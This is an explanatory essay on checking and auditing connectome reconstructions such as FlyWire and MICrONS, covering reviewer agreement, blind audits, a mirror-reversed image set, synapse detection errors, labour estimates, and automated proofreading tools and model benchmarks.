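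The experiment had no separate ground truth, so some of the extra marks in the unaided search may have been mistakes. But Plaza and colleagues suspect that the guided reviewers missed some real sites. The program was set to find about 90% of the sites, so the rest would be missing from its list. Reviewers could add a missing site if they noticed one near a suggestion, but they had little reason to look elsewhere. Two people using the same list could agree on every suggestion and miss the same synapse.

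An error in the original data can also mislead every reviewer. The images behind FlyWire were mirror-reversed, so the left side of the fly's brain appeared on the right. Voting on individual edits would not have revealed this, because proofreaders could trace every neuron correctly in the reversed images. Three members of the FlyWire community raised the problem after looking at which cells connect to the asymmetric body, a brain structure that differs between left and right. The team later confirmed that the reversal had happened during imaging.

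Reviewers can find errors by using a different kind of evidence. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, for example, compare matching neurons on the left and right sides of a larva, then go back to the images wherever the two differ. Similarly, a reviewer who checks an AI-written financial report against the original bank records may find mistakes that five people reading only the report would all miss.

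### When one reviewer is enough

Reviewing every case a second time takes a lot of work and may catch very few mistakes. If reviewers make mistakes independently, the 98% agreement on proposed joins means that each is right about 99% of the time. One person would then make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, while a majority vote of three people would make 3.

A team can get this result by having two people review each case and calling in a third only when they disagree, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. If each reviewer is right 99% of the time, about 2% of cases need the third person. Over 10,000 cases, the team would do about 10,200 more reviews than a single reviewer would and avoid 97 mistakes, or about 105 extra reviews per mistake avoided.

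Those reviews may be more useful for checking new proposals. In the male fly data, about one in five proposed joins was correct, so 105 reviews would lead to about 21 correct joins. A second look at old decisions would be hard to justify while such proposals were still waiting. Once the list gets so bad that fewer than about one in 100 new proposals is correct, the second look starts to find more errors. A team should shift to second looks earlier if its reviewers' mistakes are more harmful than the splits it hasn't fixed, as wrongly accepted joins often are.

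Second reviews prevent more errors per review for synapses than for joins. If reviewers make mistakes independently, 90% agreement implies that each is right roughly 95% of the time. At that accuracy, a team needs only about 26 extra reviews to avoid each error. But a missing synapse usually does less harm than a false merge, and many fly connections contain several synapses, so Plaza and colleagues could reasonably accept one reviewer for synapses at an agreement rate that would be worrying for joins.

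High overall agreement can also hide frequent disagreement about the rarer answer. If only 20% of proposed joins are correct, someone who rejects everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 80% of the time. Even someone who agrees with the perfect reviewer 98% of the time could reject as many as one in ten of the correct joins. Teams should therefore measure agreement separately for accepted and rejected cases before relying on one person.

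A small trial can show how many reviewers a project needs. *Large-volume en-bloc staining for electron microscopy-based connectomics* tested a new way of preparing brain tissue. Seven trained annotators started from the same 116 random points and traced each branch within a cube ten micrometres wide. The team used RESCOP to measure how often the annotators agreed and to predict how accuracy would improve with more of them. The trial required only 22.7 millimetres of tracing in total, compared with the 149 metres of cable in FlyWire.

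An organisation could do the same with a random sample of AI-written reports. Several people would review each report separately, and an expert with access to the original sources would establish the correct answers. A second reviewer on important cases will help if the reviewers mostly make different mistakes, but if they mostly miss the same things, the money would be better spent on giving one reviewer better evidence.

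## Auditing the corrected map and deciding when to stop

After proofreaders finish a neuron, the team still needs to check their work. One way is to have someone proofread a sample of finished neurons again and measure what changes. This catches slips but misses any mistake that both people make, so connectomics teams also compare their maps with other brains, light microscope images and recordings from living flies.

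### FlyWire's blind audit

Early in the FlyWire project, Dorkenwald and colleagues tried an extra round of proofreading and found that it changed little. Staff and working methods later changed, so they repeated the test on neurons from the central brain. Expert proofreaders were reviewing 3,106 segments there that the team had flagged, for example because they were small or had changed a lot since being marked complete. The team mixed in 826 randomly chosen neurons without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

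About one item in five was therefore part of the audit. Reviewers may search a neuron unusually hard if they know it is a quality test, or skim it if they know nothing has flagged it. Hiding which neurons belong to the audit makes reviewers more likely to treat both kinds alike. They may still have been able to guess, because a large neuron with no recent changes was more likely to come from the random sample.

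Choosing segments at random was as important as the blinding. The team had flagged the other segments because they looked suspicious, so their error rate would be a poor estimate for the rest of the map.

The team then compared each of the 826 neurons before and after the review, treating the later version as correct. The average F1 score was 99.2% by volume. This is a good result for the main branches of neurons in the central brain, but it leaves several questions unanswered.

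An average can hide a few bad cases. If 33 of the 826 neurons had scored 80% and all the others 100%, the average would still have been 99.2%. Scoring by volume also gives little weight to thin twigs, which FlyWire's proofreaders mostly left alone. If the reviewers followed the same policy, the twigs they left unattached would not have changed the score. The sample also did not cover the optic lobes. The 77,536 neurons that lie entirely within them are more than half of all the neurons in the map.

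The score also depends on how much the reviewers noticed. If they found only half of the remaining errors by volume, the true score would have been about 98.4%. A team could estimate the share that reviewers catch by planting known errors in some of the neurons. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the team could estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the number found by 0.7. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so this estimate could still be too low.

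### Three rounds on the same neurons

Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, tested how much a third look adds. They used FlyWire to study a pathway that carries visual information to the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons that track which way the fly is facing. The first stage of this pathway has 441 neurons on the right side of the brain, and the team had quickly proofread all of them once.

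For the test, the team picked 101 of these neurons at random, in proportion to the sizes of their four main classes. It later found that three of the classes contained subtypes, so it adjusted the sample to include at least five neurons of each, bringing the total to 113. Two people each proofread half of the sample thoroughly, then swapped halves for the third round, so both thoroughly reviewed every neuron.

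The team calculated F1 scores between rounds in two ways, by counting synapses and by counting points along each neuron's skeleton. Both measures are more sensitive to missing twigs than volume is. Proofreaders made fewer edits and added much less volume in the later rounds, and nobody changed a main backbone after the first round. Garner and colleagues concluded that one round was accurate enough to sort the neurons into types and analyse their connections, including the hundreds of neurons proofread only once.

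A drop in corrections from one round to the next can also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 100 errors in a sample and a second reviewer, working just as carefully on the corrected version, finds 20 more. If every error is equally easy to find, each reviewer catches 80% of the errors present, so the sample started with 125 errors and five remain. In practice, the errors that survive two reviews are probably harder to find, so five is best treated as a minimum.

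The result may not hold for the left side of the brain. The team chose the right side because the left had a partly detached outer layer and some distorted tissue. Some neurons on both sides have unusually dark interiors, perhaps from damage during dissection, and the software segments them badly. The team left these out when it later analysed the inputs to 84 of the neurons. That makes sense for finding a typical wiring pattern, but an audit that left out the worst cells would make the whole map look better than it is.

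### Comparisons with other evidence

The fly brain has two nearly symmetrical halves, so each half can be checked against the other. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that attachment rates mostly agreed between the two sides, except in the damaged tissue on the left, where some neurons were harder to reconstruct. But both halves were mapped from the same images by the same software and staff, so a fault that affects them equally will not show up as a difference.

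The hemibrain is a more independent check because it comes from a different fly and was made with a different kind of microscope and different segmentation software. An error caused by a fold in one brain is therefore unlikely to appear at the same place in the other. A companion study to FlyWire found that, where the two maps overlap, they largely agree on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections. This agreement is much better evidence than agreement between two people looking at the same images.

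Both maps are missing many twigs, and neither includes electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because the images are not detailed enough to show them. FlyWire's team also started from the hemibrain's cell types when it classified neurons in the central brain, so agreement about types is less independent than agreement about wiring.

While matching neurons between the male fly map and other datasets, Berg and colleagues revised the types of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. Earlier work that matched the hemibrain to FlyWire had revised more than 44% of the cell types. These figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of neurons and the other a share of types, but the large drop suggests that researchers are settling on the same classification.

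A difference between two brains isn't always an error. Berg and colleagues identified 262 cell types that only males have, and some neurons involved in memory vary a lot between individual flies. Garner and colleagues found a neuron on the left side that went to a different region from its expected partners. They found no similar neuron elsewhere in the same brain or in the hemibrain, and concluded that the fly might have developed abnormally. If so, an automatic rule that corrected every outlier would have removed a real feature of this animal.

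Light microscopes can show the overall shape of a single labelled neuron, so they can reveal that a main branch is missing from the map, but they can't resolve individual synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues checked FlyWire against light microscope images of neurons that look almost the same in every fly. When the images and the map conflict, as they sometimes do, someone has to work out which is wrong. For example, earlier light microscopy had suggested that one class of neurons in the compass pathway sent branches into two layers of the optic lobe where Garner and colleagues found none. The team attributed another mismatch, in the route taken by a later group of neurons, to the lower resolution of light microscopy.

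The team also tested the map on living flies. They traced connections back from the compass and predicted that one type of neuron would respond to tall, narrow strips of the visual field and another to smaller patches. They then showed flies small squares of light in 38 positions and recorded the neurons' activity. On average, the first type responded to areas 76 degrees high and 31 degrees wide, and the second to areas 59 degrees high and 30 degrees wide.

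Garner and colleagues call this a precise match with their predictions. The difference in shape was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, although the first type's strips were somewhat narrower than the roughly 40 degrees the map implied. An experiment like this can confirm a pathway's overall pattern, but it would be unlikely to reveal that a neuron was missing a few of its synapses.

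### The mirror-image brain

None of the usual measurements could have shown that the images behind FlyWire were reversed from left to right. A mirror image preserves every length, volume and contact, including each neuron's synapses and partners, so the F1 score, variation of information, expected run length and attachment rate stay the same.

Comparing the two halves of the brain would not have helped, because they had changed places. The three people who noticed the problem from the asymmetric body used knowledge about flies that was not in the images.

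Most research on the map remained valid despite the mistake. For example, a neuron that crosses from one side of the brain to the other also crosses in the mirror image. But any claim specifically about the left side would have been wrong. Researchers also match neurons in FlyWire with their continuations in maps of the nerve cord from other flies, and anyone who relied on the side labels could have matched neurons on the left of one fly with neurons on the right of another.

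Dorkenwald and colleagues changed the labels to show the true sides, but for technical reasons they could not flip the images. In a front view, the fly's left therefore appears on the viewer's left, whereas on a real fly it would be on the viewer's right. Users have to know this to read the images correctly. Future teams could guard against the problem by cutting a notch in one side of the sample before imaging and checking which side it appears on.

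Reviewers of AI-written reports could face a similar problem if every report draws on the same spreadsheet and someone has swapped two of its column headings. Each report will match the spreadsheet and agree with the others, but someone who knows roughly what the figures should be may notice the mistake in a minute.

### Errors from the synapse detector

FlyWire's proofreaders did not check individual synapses, so the detection program's mistakes stayed in the map however well people traced the cells. The program proposed about 244 million synapses. The FlyWire team removed duplicates, low-scoring proposals and those with an end outside any segment, which left about 130 million. The three cubes of tissue in the program's training data make up only about one part in 47,000 of the brain's synapse-rich tissue.

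*New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (2025) describes a replacement for the old synapse detection program, which had performed poorly on neurons with dark interiors, synapses between two axons, and complex synapses with several receiving sites. The researchers built up new training examples over repeated rounds, trained new networks, and ran them on the entire brain.

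They tested the networks on difficult cells, including neurons that sense light and neurons that detect antenna movements. They also tested them in two regions where the old program's developers had tested their work. F1 rose by as much as 0.23 on the difficult cells and stayed about the same in those two regions. An audit limited to those regions would have given little reason to replace the old program.

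Average scores also hid much of the problem. When the researchers used connections alone to predict each neuron's type, the new synapses raised the overall score only from 0.91 to 0.93. Teams therefore need to score the unusual groups separately, even if those groups are a small part of the data.

The researchers also used checks that don't require people to mark synapses by hand. With the new synapses, connections on the left and right sides matched each other better, especially for the light-sensing neurons, and neurons of the same type had more similar connections. Random detection errors would tend to make matching cells look less alike, though neither test proves that a particular synapse is real.

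### Estimating the labour

Hundreds of people in more than 50 laboratories worked on FlyWire, often proofreading and analysing neurons at the same time. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore estimated the total effort from the number of edits:

3,013,513 edits × 79 seconds = 238 million seconds

238 million seconds = about 66,100 hours

66,100 hours / 2,000 hours per year = about 33 person-years

The 79 seconds is the least certain number. For the first round of proofreading, the team used the average time per edit recorded early in the project, when people were working on whole cells. The second round covered smaller segments that usually needed only one to five edits, so the team used the slower average from timed tasks of that size. Because the two rounds had similar numbers of tasks, the team took the midpoint of the two averages.

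This could make the total too high, because the first round probably had more edits per task, in which case its faster speed should count for more. If first-round tasks needed 20 edits at 40 seconds each and second-round tasks needed three at 118 seconds each, the midpoint would be 79 seconds, but the average over all edits would be about 50 seconds, which would reduce the total to 21 person-years. These speeds are invented, only to show how much the choice of average can matter. Each ten-second change in the average changes the total by about four person-years.

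The estimate also leaves out training, coordination and naming the cells, so it is too low as a measure of the whole project. Dorkenwald and colleagues call any such figure a rough estimate.

The table compares FlyWire with two other fly maps. The last column assumes a 2,000-hour year for all three.

| Map | Estimated person-years | Neurons | Hours per neuron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hemibrain | 50 | about 25,000 | 4.0 |
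| FlyWire | 33 | 139,255 | 0.5 |
| Male nervous system | 44 | 166,691 | 0.5 |

FlyWire's team may not have been eight times as efficient as the hemibrain's. Most of FlyWire's neurons are in the optic lobes, whereas the hemibrain covers mainly the central brain, where FlyWire's neurons are about three times as long on average. Neurons are also hard to count in a partial map. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports around 25,000 in the hemibrain, but Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that only about 20,000 of them are largely intact. The hemibrain's proofreaders also had to deal with pieces of many other neurons cut off at the edges of the volume.

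The software improved between projects, and the teams may have counted different activities as proofreading. They also stopped at slightly different levels of completeness. Berg and colleagues report attachment rates of 94% for presynaptic sites and 42% for postsynaptic sites in the male map, close to FlyWire's, but these rates also depend on how many synapses each team's detector found. Berg and colleagues suggest that future projects report the share of connections with both ends on proofread neurons, which is 40.1% in the male map. Only these connections can appear in the wiring diagram.

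The US National Institutes of Health has begun a project to map a whole mouse brain from about an exabyte of images, roughly 500 times as much data as MICrONS collected from its cubic millimetre of cortex. At the MICrONS rates of 100 to 1,000 edits per axon and about 500 edits per person per week, proofreading a million axons would take between 4,000 and 40,000 person-years, and a mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons.

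This calculation is crude. Many mouse neurons are small and might need fewer edits, but axons in a whole brain would be longer than those in the MICrONS block, which end at its edges. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, no project could proofread a mouse brain in the same way. The work would have to rely on much better software.

### When to stop

FlyWire could have continued attaching twigs. Reaching a postsynaptic attachment rate of 50% would have required attaching at least 700,000 fragments. These would have added about 6.9 million postsynaptic sites, an average of fewer than ten per fragment.

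The next improvement would probably have taken even more work, because a sensible team attaches the fragments with the most synapses first. In the male fly map, the remaining orphans average about two postsynaptic sites each. If the same were true of FlyWire's remaining fragments, adding another 6.9 million sites would require attaching nearly 3.5 million fragments, which is more than the number of edits in the entire project so far.

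Dorkenwald and colleagues concluded that any large improvement would have to come from better images, alignment and automatic reconstruction. That is a good reason to stop even with many errors left. If new software is likely to attach most of the twigs within a few years, attaching them by hand now will soon prove unnecessary. Waiting makes less sense when someone needs the answer immediately, or when the missing pieces could lead to a harmful decision.

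A project also doesn't have to stop everywhere at once. FlyWire's central team finished its planned rounds of proofreading, but the map stayed open for editing, so a researcher who needs the twigs of 20 particular neurons can add them. The people who benefit from the extra accuracy then do the extra work, and they can best judge whether it is worthwhile.

One way to judge whether more proofreading would matter is to check whether earlier proofreading changed the conclusions. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyses version 630 of FlyWire, in which the central brain was finished but the optic lobes were about 80% complete. The table compares version 630 with the later version 783.

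| FlyWire version | Neurons | Connections above the cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| 630 | 127,978 | 2,613,129 |
| 783 | 139,255 | 2,701,601 |

The later version had 8.8% more neurons but only 3.4% more connections. Most of the added neurons were light-sensing cells, and the researchers did not expect them to change whole-brain results much. That seems reasonable for broad statistics, but a count of light-sensing cells from version 630 would have been badly wrong. A team can test its own question by repeating the analysis on an older release. If the answer hardly changes, further work of the same kind probably won't change it much either.

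This test works only for the kinds of error people fixed between the two releases. FlyWire's proofreaders fixed neurons in both versions but did not correct synapses, so the results could have been stable between versions and still changed when the new synapse detector arrived.

### Publishing an unfinished map

FlyWire opened to other fly researchers soon after it began in 2019. Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that keeping a map private until it is finished prevents discoveries along the way, and several groups did publish studies of completed parts while work continued on the rest. But an open map that keeps changing can cause confusion, because two researchers may look up the same neuron a month apart and get different answers.

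Numbered releases solve much of this problem. Researchers can report using version 783, and anyone can check their results on the same version. The release also has to identify the synapse detector, because when FlyWire adopted the new detections, a neuron's synapse count could change even if nobody had edited the neuron.

Users also need to know which parts of a release they can trust. In FlyWire, anyone with editing access could mark a neuron as complete, meaning it was ready for analysis but might still contain errors. Others could still edit it. Because edits change which pieces belong to a segment, the system attached each mark to a fixed point in the images and looked up whichever segment contained that point. The team asked people to mark a neuron again after editing it, to show the change was deliberate.

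Edit histories show who did the work. Garner and colleagues published a record of how much each user had edited every neuron in their study, and credited any laboratory that had made at least 10% of a neuron's edits. They also published every name that users had given each neuron, with the date and the person responsible. If an audit shows that one proofreader has repeatedly misread a certain kind of branch, the team can use such records to find and check that person's other edits without reviewing the whole map again.

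A single "complete" label for a whole cell can be too simple. MICrONS records the proofreading status of a cell's axon and dendrites separately, so a researcher can use a cell with clean dendrites and an unfinished axon to study the signals it receives. The same cell would be a poor choice for studying where its signals go, since many of its outgoing connections would be missing.

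## Letting software accept corrections without review

A project's edit history records what proofreaders saw and what they decided, so it can be used to train a model that checks the segmentation software's work. If the model is accurate enough, a team can use automatic acceptance, which applies a proposed correction without human review when its score passes a set threshold. In the 2017 guided proofreading study, automatic acceptance did about as well as two experts on a tiny piece of mouse cortex. Two large projects have since made almost 350,000 edits this way.

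### Training a model on proofreaders' decisions

Huang and colleagues built a system called Autoproof for the male fly map. They could retrieve the segmentation before and after each manual edit from the project's database, so getting training examples took little extra work.

For each proposed join, a neural network receives a cube of the original images, about one micrometre across and centred on the spot where the two segments might connect. It also receives two masks, one marking each segment's voxels, because without them it could not tell the two segments from the other branches in the cube. The network then scores the join.

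The team also tried adding information from outside the cube. They described the segments' combined shape with 2,048 points from a region almost ten micrometres across, and they compared the segments' synaptic partners, since two pieces of one neuron should tend to share partners. Proofreaders had noticed that real branches often end at a synapse, so a fragment that stops elsewhere is often the result of a false split. The team used this as another input. Most of the predictive value still came from the small cube of images.

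The 40,000 training decisions were split evenly between accepted and rejected joins. In the 20,000 test decisions, about one join in five was correct, which is the natural proportion.

At one threshold, the network reached about 90% precision and 90% recall on the test decisions. Precision and recall are equal only when the network flags as many proposals as there are correct joins, which is 4,000 here, so checking only the flagged proposals finds about 90% of the correct joins in 20% of the tasks.

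The other 400 correct joins are among the 16,000 proposals that nobody checks. Proofreaders would have to check an average of 40 proposals to find each one. Huang and colleagues describe the method as introducing no errors, which is true in the sense that a person still confirms every join. But 400 splits that a full review could have repaired remain in the map.

If the team accepted all 4,000 flagged joins without review, 400 of them would create false merges. Accepting joins automatically therefore requires a much stricter threshold than flagging them for people to review.

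Precision also depends on how common correct joins are. In this test, the network wrongly flagged 400 of the 16,000 incorrect proposals, or 2.5%. Suppose only one proposal in 20 were correct, and the network still flagged 90% of the correct ones and 2.5% of the others. Out of 20,000 proposals, it would flag 900 correct joins and 475 incorrect ones, so its precision would fall to about 65%. A team that moves a model to a new task has to measure its precision again, even if the images are the same.

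### Attaching 200,000 orphan fragments

The Autoproof team let the software accept corrections without review when they applied it to orphan fragments. Proofreaders had already tried to attach the largest orphans in the male fly map. About a million smaller ones, each with between 10 and 100 synaptic connections, remained in the central brain and nerve cord, and nobody was going to examine them by hand. The network scored every contact between one of these orphans and a proofread neuron.

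The network was trained on focused proofreading, not orphan linking. In a pilot study on orphans that people had already worked on, its precision was high but its recall was lower than before. The lower recall does little harm, because an orphan the network misses stays unattached.

Huang and colleagues then audited a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins. One proofreader marked the joins that were unambiguously correct. That proofreader and a second one then each classified the rest as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the images. They sometimes disagreed. The team calculated precision for each person and for a combined version that counted a join as correct if either person had accepted it. Precision was above 95% for much of the range of scores. The team chose a threshold at which one proofreader's judgments implied an error rate below 3%.

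The software accepted about 200,000 joins above this threshold. The table sets the gains against the likely errors.

| Result of automatic acceptance | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Joins accepted | about 200,000 |
| Wrong joins, at an error rate of 3% | up to about 6,000 |
| Postsynaptic sites added | 2.4 million |
| Presynaptic sites added | 309,000 |
| Increase in connections with both ends on identified neurons | 1.3 percentage points |
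| Equivalent human work | about 4 person-years |

The last figure assumes that one person can link 200 orphans a day, so linking 200,000 would take 1,000 working days. Nobody was going to do this work, so the benefit was a more complete map rather than savings on wages. The audit took much less work, since even at 200 cases a day, one person could review 2,000 joins in ten days.

Whether 6,000 wrong joins are acceptable depends on their size. Berg and colleagues argue that each orphan has so few synapses that a single mistake hardly affects the overall wiring. The average accepted fragment added 12 postsynaptic sites. If the wrong fragments were typical, they put about 72,000 sites on the wrong neurons, or roughly one in 1,800 of the postsynaptic sites on proofread neurons. That is a small error in exchange for 2.4 million additional sites. The wrong joins could still mislead someone studying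 a single small neuron, because a fragment with several synapses from the same partner could create a false connection strong enough to pass a five-synapse cutoff.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. If 1,000 of the audited joins were above the threshold and 30 of them were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 4%, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 wrong joins. The team used the same sample to choose the threshold and to estimate its error rate, which tends to make the estimate slightly too low. Reviewing a new random sample of the accepted joins would have corrected for this. Having the second proofreader check some of the joins the first considered obvious would also have helped, since nobody else looked at those.

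Proofreaders who judged proposed joins in the fly medulla were each wrong about 1% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent. Autoproof's accepted joins may therefore be wrong a few times as often as human decisions, although the tasks were different.

### NEURD's rules for removing false merges

Autoproof can only join segments, so it cannot repair false merges. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes software that splits falsely merged segments in maps of mouse and human cortex. People wrote its rules by hand, based on what neuroscientists know about the shapes of neurons.

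NEURD converts a neuron's three-dimensional surface into a tree, with the cell body as the root and each stretch of branch between two forks as a node. For each node, the software records features such as its width, its synapse density and the angle at which it leaves its parent. It then applies rules that flag combinations of features rarely found in real neurons. A sudden change in a dendrite's width may mean that a piece of another cell is attached, as may an axon branch that turns sharply back towards the cell body. When a rule detects an error, the software cuts the tree there and returns everything beyond the cut to the pool of unattached fragments.

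Celii and colleagues tested the full set of rules on cells that people had already proofread. The table shows the results for the outgoing synapses of 122 excitatory mouse neurons, which tend to make their targets more active.

| | True synapses | False synapses | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before NEURD | 3,636 | 24,754 | 13% |
| After NEURD | 2,216 | 324 | 87% |

Before NEURD corrected these axons, seven out of eight of their synapses belonged to other cells. NEURD removed almost all of the false synapses, but also 39% of the true ones. The full loss is larger, because the test counted only synapses that the segmentation had already attached to the right neuron and left out those on missing parts of the axon. In segments with one cell body, NEURD kept 99% of the true synapses on dendrites.

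Celii and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that false synapses can ruin an analysis, while many studies can work with a representative sample of the true ones. That is reasonable for a study of which cell types connect, but the surviving synapses may not be representative in every respect. For example, a rule that removes axon branches for turning back will also remove some real branches that do so, so the corrected cells would be poorly suited to studying how axons turn.

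False merges especially distorted the strongest connections in the map. The uncorrected data contained more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons that seemed to share at least four synapses, and NEURD identified about 97% of these as the result of merge errors. Requiring a minimum number of synapses gives little protection, because one false merge can add many synapses between the same two cells.

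The team was more careful about which edits it applied to the public map. Experienced proofreaders judged the software's proposed cuts, and the team used their answers to adjust the rules and select the most reliable cuts. Proofreaders agreed with 99% of the selected cuts where one axon had merged with another and 95% where an axon had merged with a dendrite. The team then applied nearly 150,000 such edits to the MICrONS map in bulk. At those rates, between about 1,500 and 7,500 of the edits would be wrong, depending on the mix of the two kinds.

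NEURD can't detect a merge in which two cells join end to end in a straight line, because the tree shows a single ordinary branch. It also needs a cell body to serve as the root. *ConnectomeBench* tested NEURD on its own collection of merge errors, but only 14 examples met the software's requirements, and it identified none of them correctly. This doesn't contradict the 99% agreement, which measures how often NEURD's most confident cuts are right, while this small test measures how many known errors it can find.

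*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) examined whether neurons that respond to similar images are more likely to connect. People proofread 148 sending neurons by hand, removing false merges and extending the axons. NEURD removed false merges from the 4,811 neurons that received their signals.

This division of labour was sensible because axons needed missing pieces added, which NEURD can't do, while the automatic segmentation had already captured most of the dendrites. Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses connect with each other more often. Any remaining false merges would have assigned some synapses to the wrong receiving cells, which would usually make such a pattern harder to see.

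### Choosing a threshold for each kind of error

The difference between 99% and 95% agreement is one reason not to use the same threshold for every kind of edit. Another is that a wrong cut leaves a true branch unattached, while a wrong join creates connections that don't exist.

Suppose that checking an edit takes one minute and that a wrong edit does as much damage as wasting h minutes of work. If p is the probability that the edit is correct, accepting it unseen costs an average of (1 − p) × h minutes. This is better than having a reliable person check it if:

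(1 − p) × h < 1

If a wrong edit does 20 minutes' worth of damage, automatic acceptance makes sense when the chance of error is below 5%. Wrongly joining two large neurons might do 1,000 minutes' worth of damage, so the limit would be 0.1%. Plaza also used probability and impact to calculate a risk score and decide which cases people should see first.

Some orphans are too small to be worth even a minute of someone's time, so the team has to either accept the proposed join without review or leave the fragment alone. If a wrong join does ten times as much harm as a correct join does good, the team should accept only joins with a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. A 3% limit on the chance of error would make sense if a wrong join did about 32 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

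These limits apply to individual edits, while an audit usually reports an average. Suppose that software accepts 200,000 joins, and that 1% of the 150,000 with the highest scores are wrong, compared with 9% of the other 50,000. The average error rate is 3%, but the lowest-scoring quarter contains 4,500 of the 6,000 mistakes. A team could greatly improve the result by having people review that quarter or by leaving those fragments unattached, so it should audit the edits just above the threshold separately.

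Each kind of edit needs its own sample. If reviewers check 100 edits of one kind and find no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A mixed sample of 300 might include only ten cuts between axons and dendrites, far too few to justify accepting thousands of them without review.

### Training general models to proofread

Autoproof and NEURD each handle one kind of error and were developed on particular maps. A more general model could save each new project from building its own tools.

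*ConnectomeBench* tested language models that accept images, without special training. The models received images of the segments' three-dimensional shapes from the top, side and front. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on yes-or-no questions about proposed joins, with 75% accuracy on fly data and 79% on mouse data. Trained students scored 84% and 90%. On merge errors, o4-mini scored 63% and 62%, and the students scored 74% and 80%.

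Some models had strong biases. For example, o4-mini rejected many of the proposed joins, so a team using it would have left many neurons in pieces. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all of them, which would have added many false merges to the map.

The researchers also found some mistaken assumptions in o4-mini's explanations. It tended to expect a correct join to add a small, thin extension, and to treat a large gap between segments as proof that they were separate, although missing image slices can also cause a gap. The team wrote seven guidelines to correct such assumptions, which raised o4-mini's accuracy on joins by 11 or 12 percentage points and produced the scores above.

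These models are now out of date. The benchmark's successor, *ConnectomeBench2*, came out in June 2026 with 716,485 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. Its developers trained a single image model on the electron microscope images and the segments' shapes. They report human-level accuracy at deciding whether to join segments and at identifying merge errors. The model doesn't determine how to split a merged segment.

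In September 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* tested general models on the same data. Without training, three open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored at or near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Many of the open models in the study gave the same answer every time.

Two closed models did somewhat better without training. On a smaller set of mouse and fly cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73% on mouse splits and 65% on fly splits, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67% and 63%. Both scored 57% on merge errors in flies. Showing them four solved examples usually helped, but neither scored above 77% on any task.

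Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights for each open model and left the original model unchanged. The best one, Gemma 4 12B, then scored 95.0% on splits and 90.9% on merges across the full test set. The image model that came with the dataset scored 94.2% and 91.1% using only the microscope images. After fine-tuning, a general model therefore performed about as well as a specialised one on data similar to its training data.

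Even these scores would not justify accepting every answer. Suppose one proposed join in five is correct, and a model judges 95% of both correct and incorrect joins accurately. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would accept 1,900 correct joins and 400 incorrect ones, so 17% of those it accepted would be wrong. The problem is worse for merge errors if they are rare. If one site in 100 contains a merge error and the model is right 90.9% of the time on both kinds of site, only about 9% of the sites it flags will contain one. A stricter threshold could reduce these errors, but the team would have to measure by how much.

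### When the data change

Even a well-calibrated model like the one in *ConnectomeBench2* can lose its calibration on unfamiliar data. This makes automatic acceptance dangerous because the same threshold may then let through many more errors. Accepting 200,000 joins scored at 97% creates 6,000 errors if the score is accurate, but 30,000 if only 85% of those joins are right in a new kind of tissue.

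The table shows how accuracy varied between species in the September 2026 benchmark for models trained on a few thousand mouse and fly examples. It gives the best result from each group, so different rows may come from different models.

| Task | Fine-tuned vision-language models | Specialised image networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mouse splits | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Fly splits | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Human splits | 83.1% | 85.4% |
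| Zebrafish splits | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Mouse merges | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Fly merges | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| Human merges | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| Zebrafish merges | 82.7% | 74.7% |

The vision-language models and the specialised networks both did worse on human data. On merge errors in this unfamiliar species, the vision-language models did considerably better, perhaps because they had already been trained on a much wider range of images.

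The scores for the full test set barely measure how well a model does on these species. Of the set's 46,411 cases about merge errors, only 60 are from humans and 54 from zebrafish, so a model could get all 114 wrong and its overall score would hardly change.

*ConnectomeBench2* uses the distance between new data and the training data to predict such failures. This distance is a useful warning because a team can calculate it before anyone has labelled the new cases. A large distance should stop automatic acceptance until people have audited a new sample. A small distance is weaker evidence that automatic acceptance is safe, because the data could differ in a way the measure doesn't capture.

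The team may need a new audit even within the same map. Once software has attached the easiest 200,000 orphans, the rest will be harder on average, so the old error rate no longer applies. The old rate also stops applying if the team changes the segmentation software, because the new version will make different mistakes.

### Keeping automatic edits reversible

An audit is most useful if the team can undo the edits it finds unreliable. NEURD stores the rule and settings that produced each correction. If people discover that one rule often fails in a particular layer of the cortex, they can find all the edits it produced there. A neural network's score doesn't show the reason for a decision, but a team can still record it with the model version and the batch.

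An edit gets harder to undo once other people build on it. Suppose software attaches an orphan to the wrong neuron and a proofreader then adds three more fragments to that orphan. Removing the orphan will also remove the three fragments, and someone has to check whether each one belongs with the orphan or with the neuron. It is therefore better to audit a batch soon after the software applies it, before people have done much more work on those cells.

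The record should also show whether a person or a program made each edit. Otherwise, a team might mistake the previous model's errors for human decisions and train its next model on them.

### Learning the reviewers' habits

A model that learns from proofreaders will also learn some of their mistakes, and a test based on the same people's decisions can't reveal those mistakes. Suppose a team's reviewers are wrong on 50 of 1,000 test cases. A model that copies them perfectly scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A model that gets every case right scores only 95%, so the team would choose the less accurate model.

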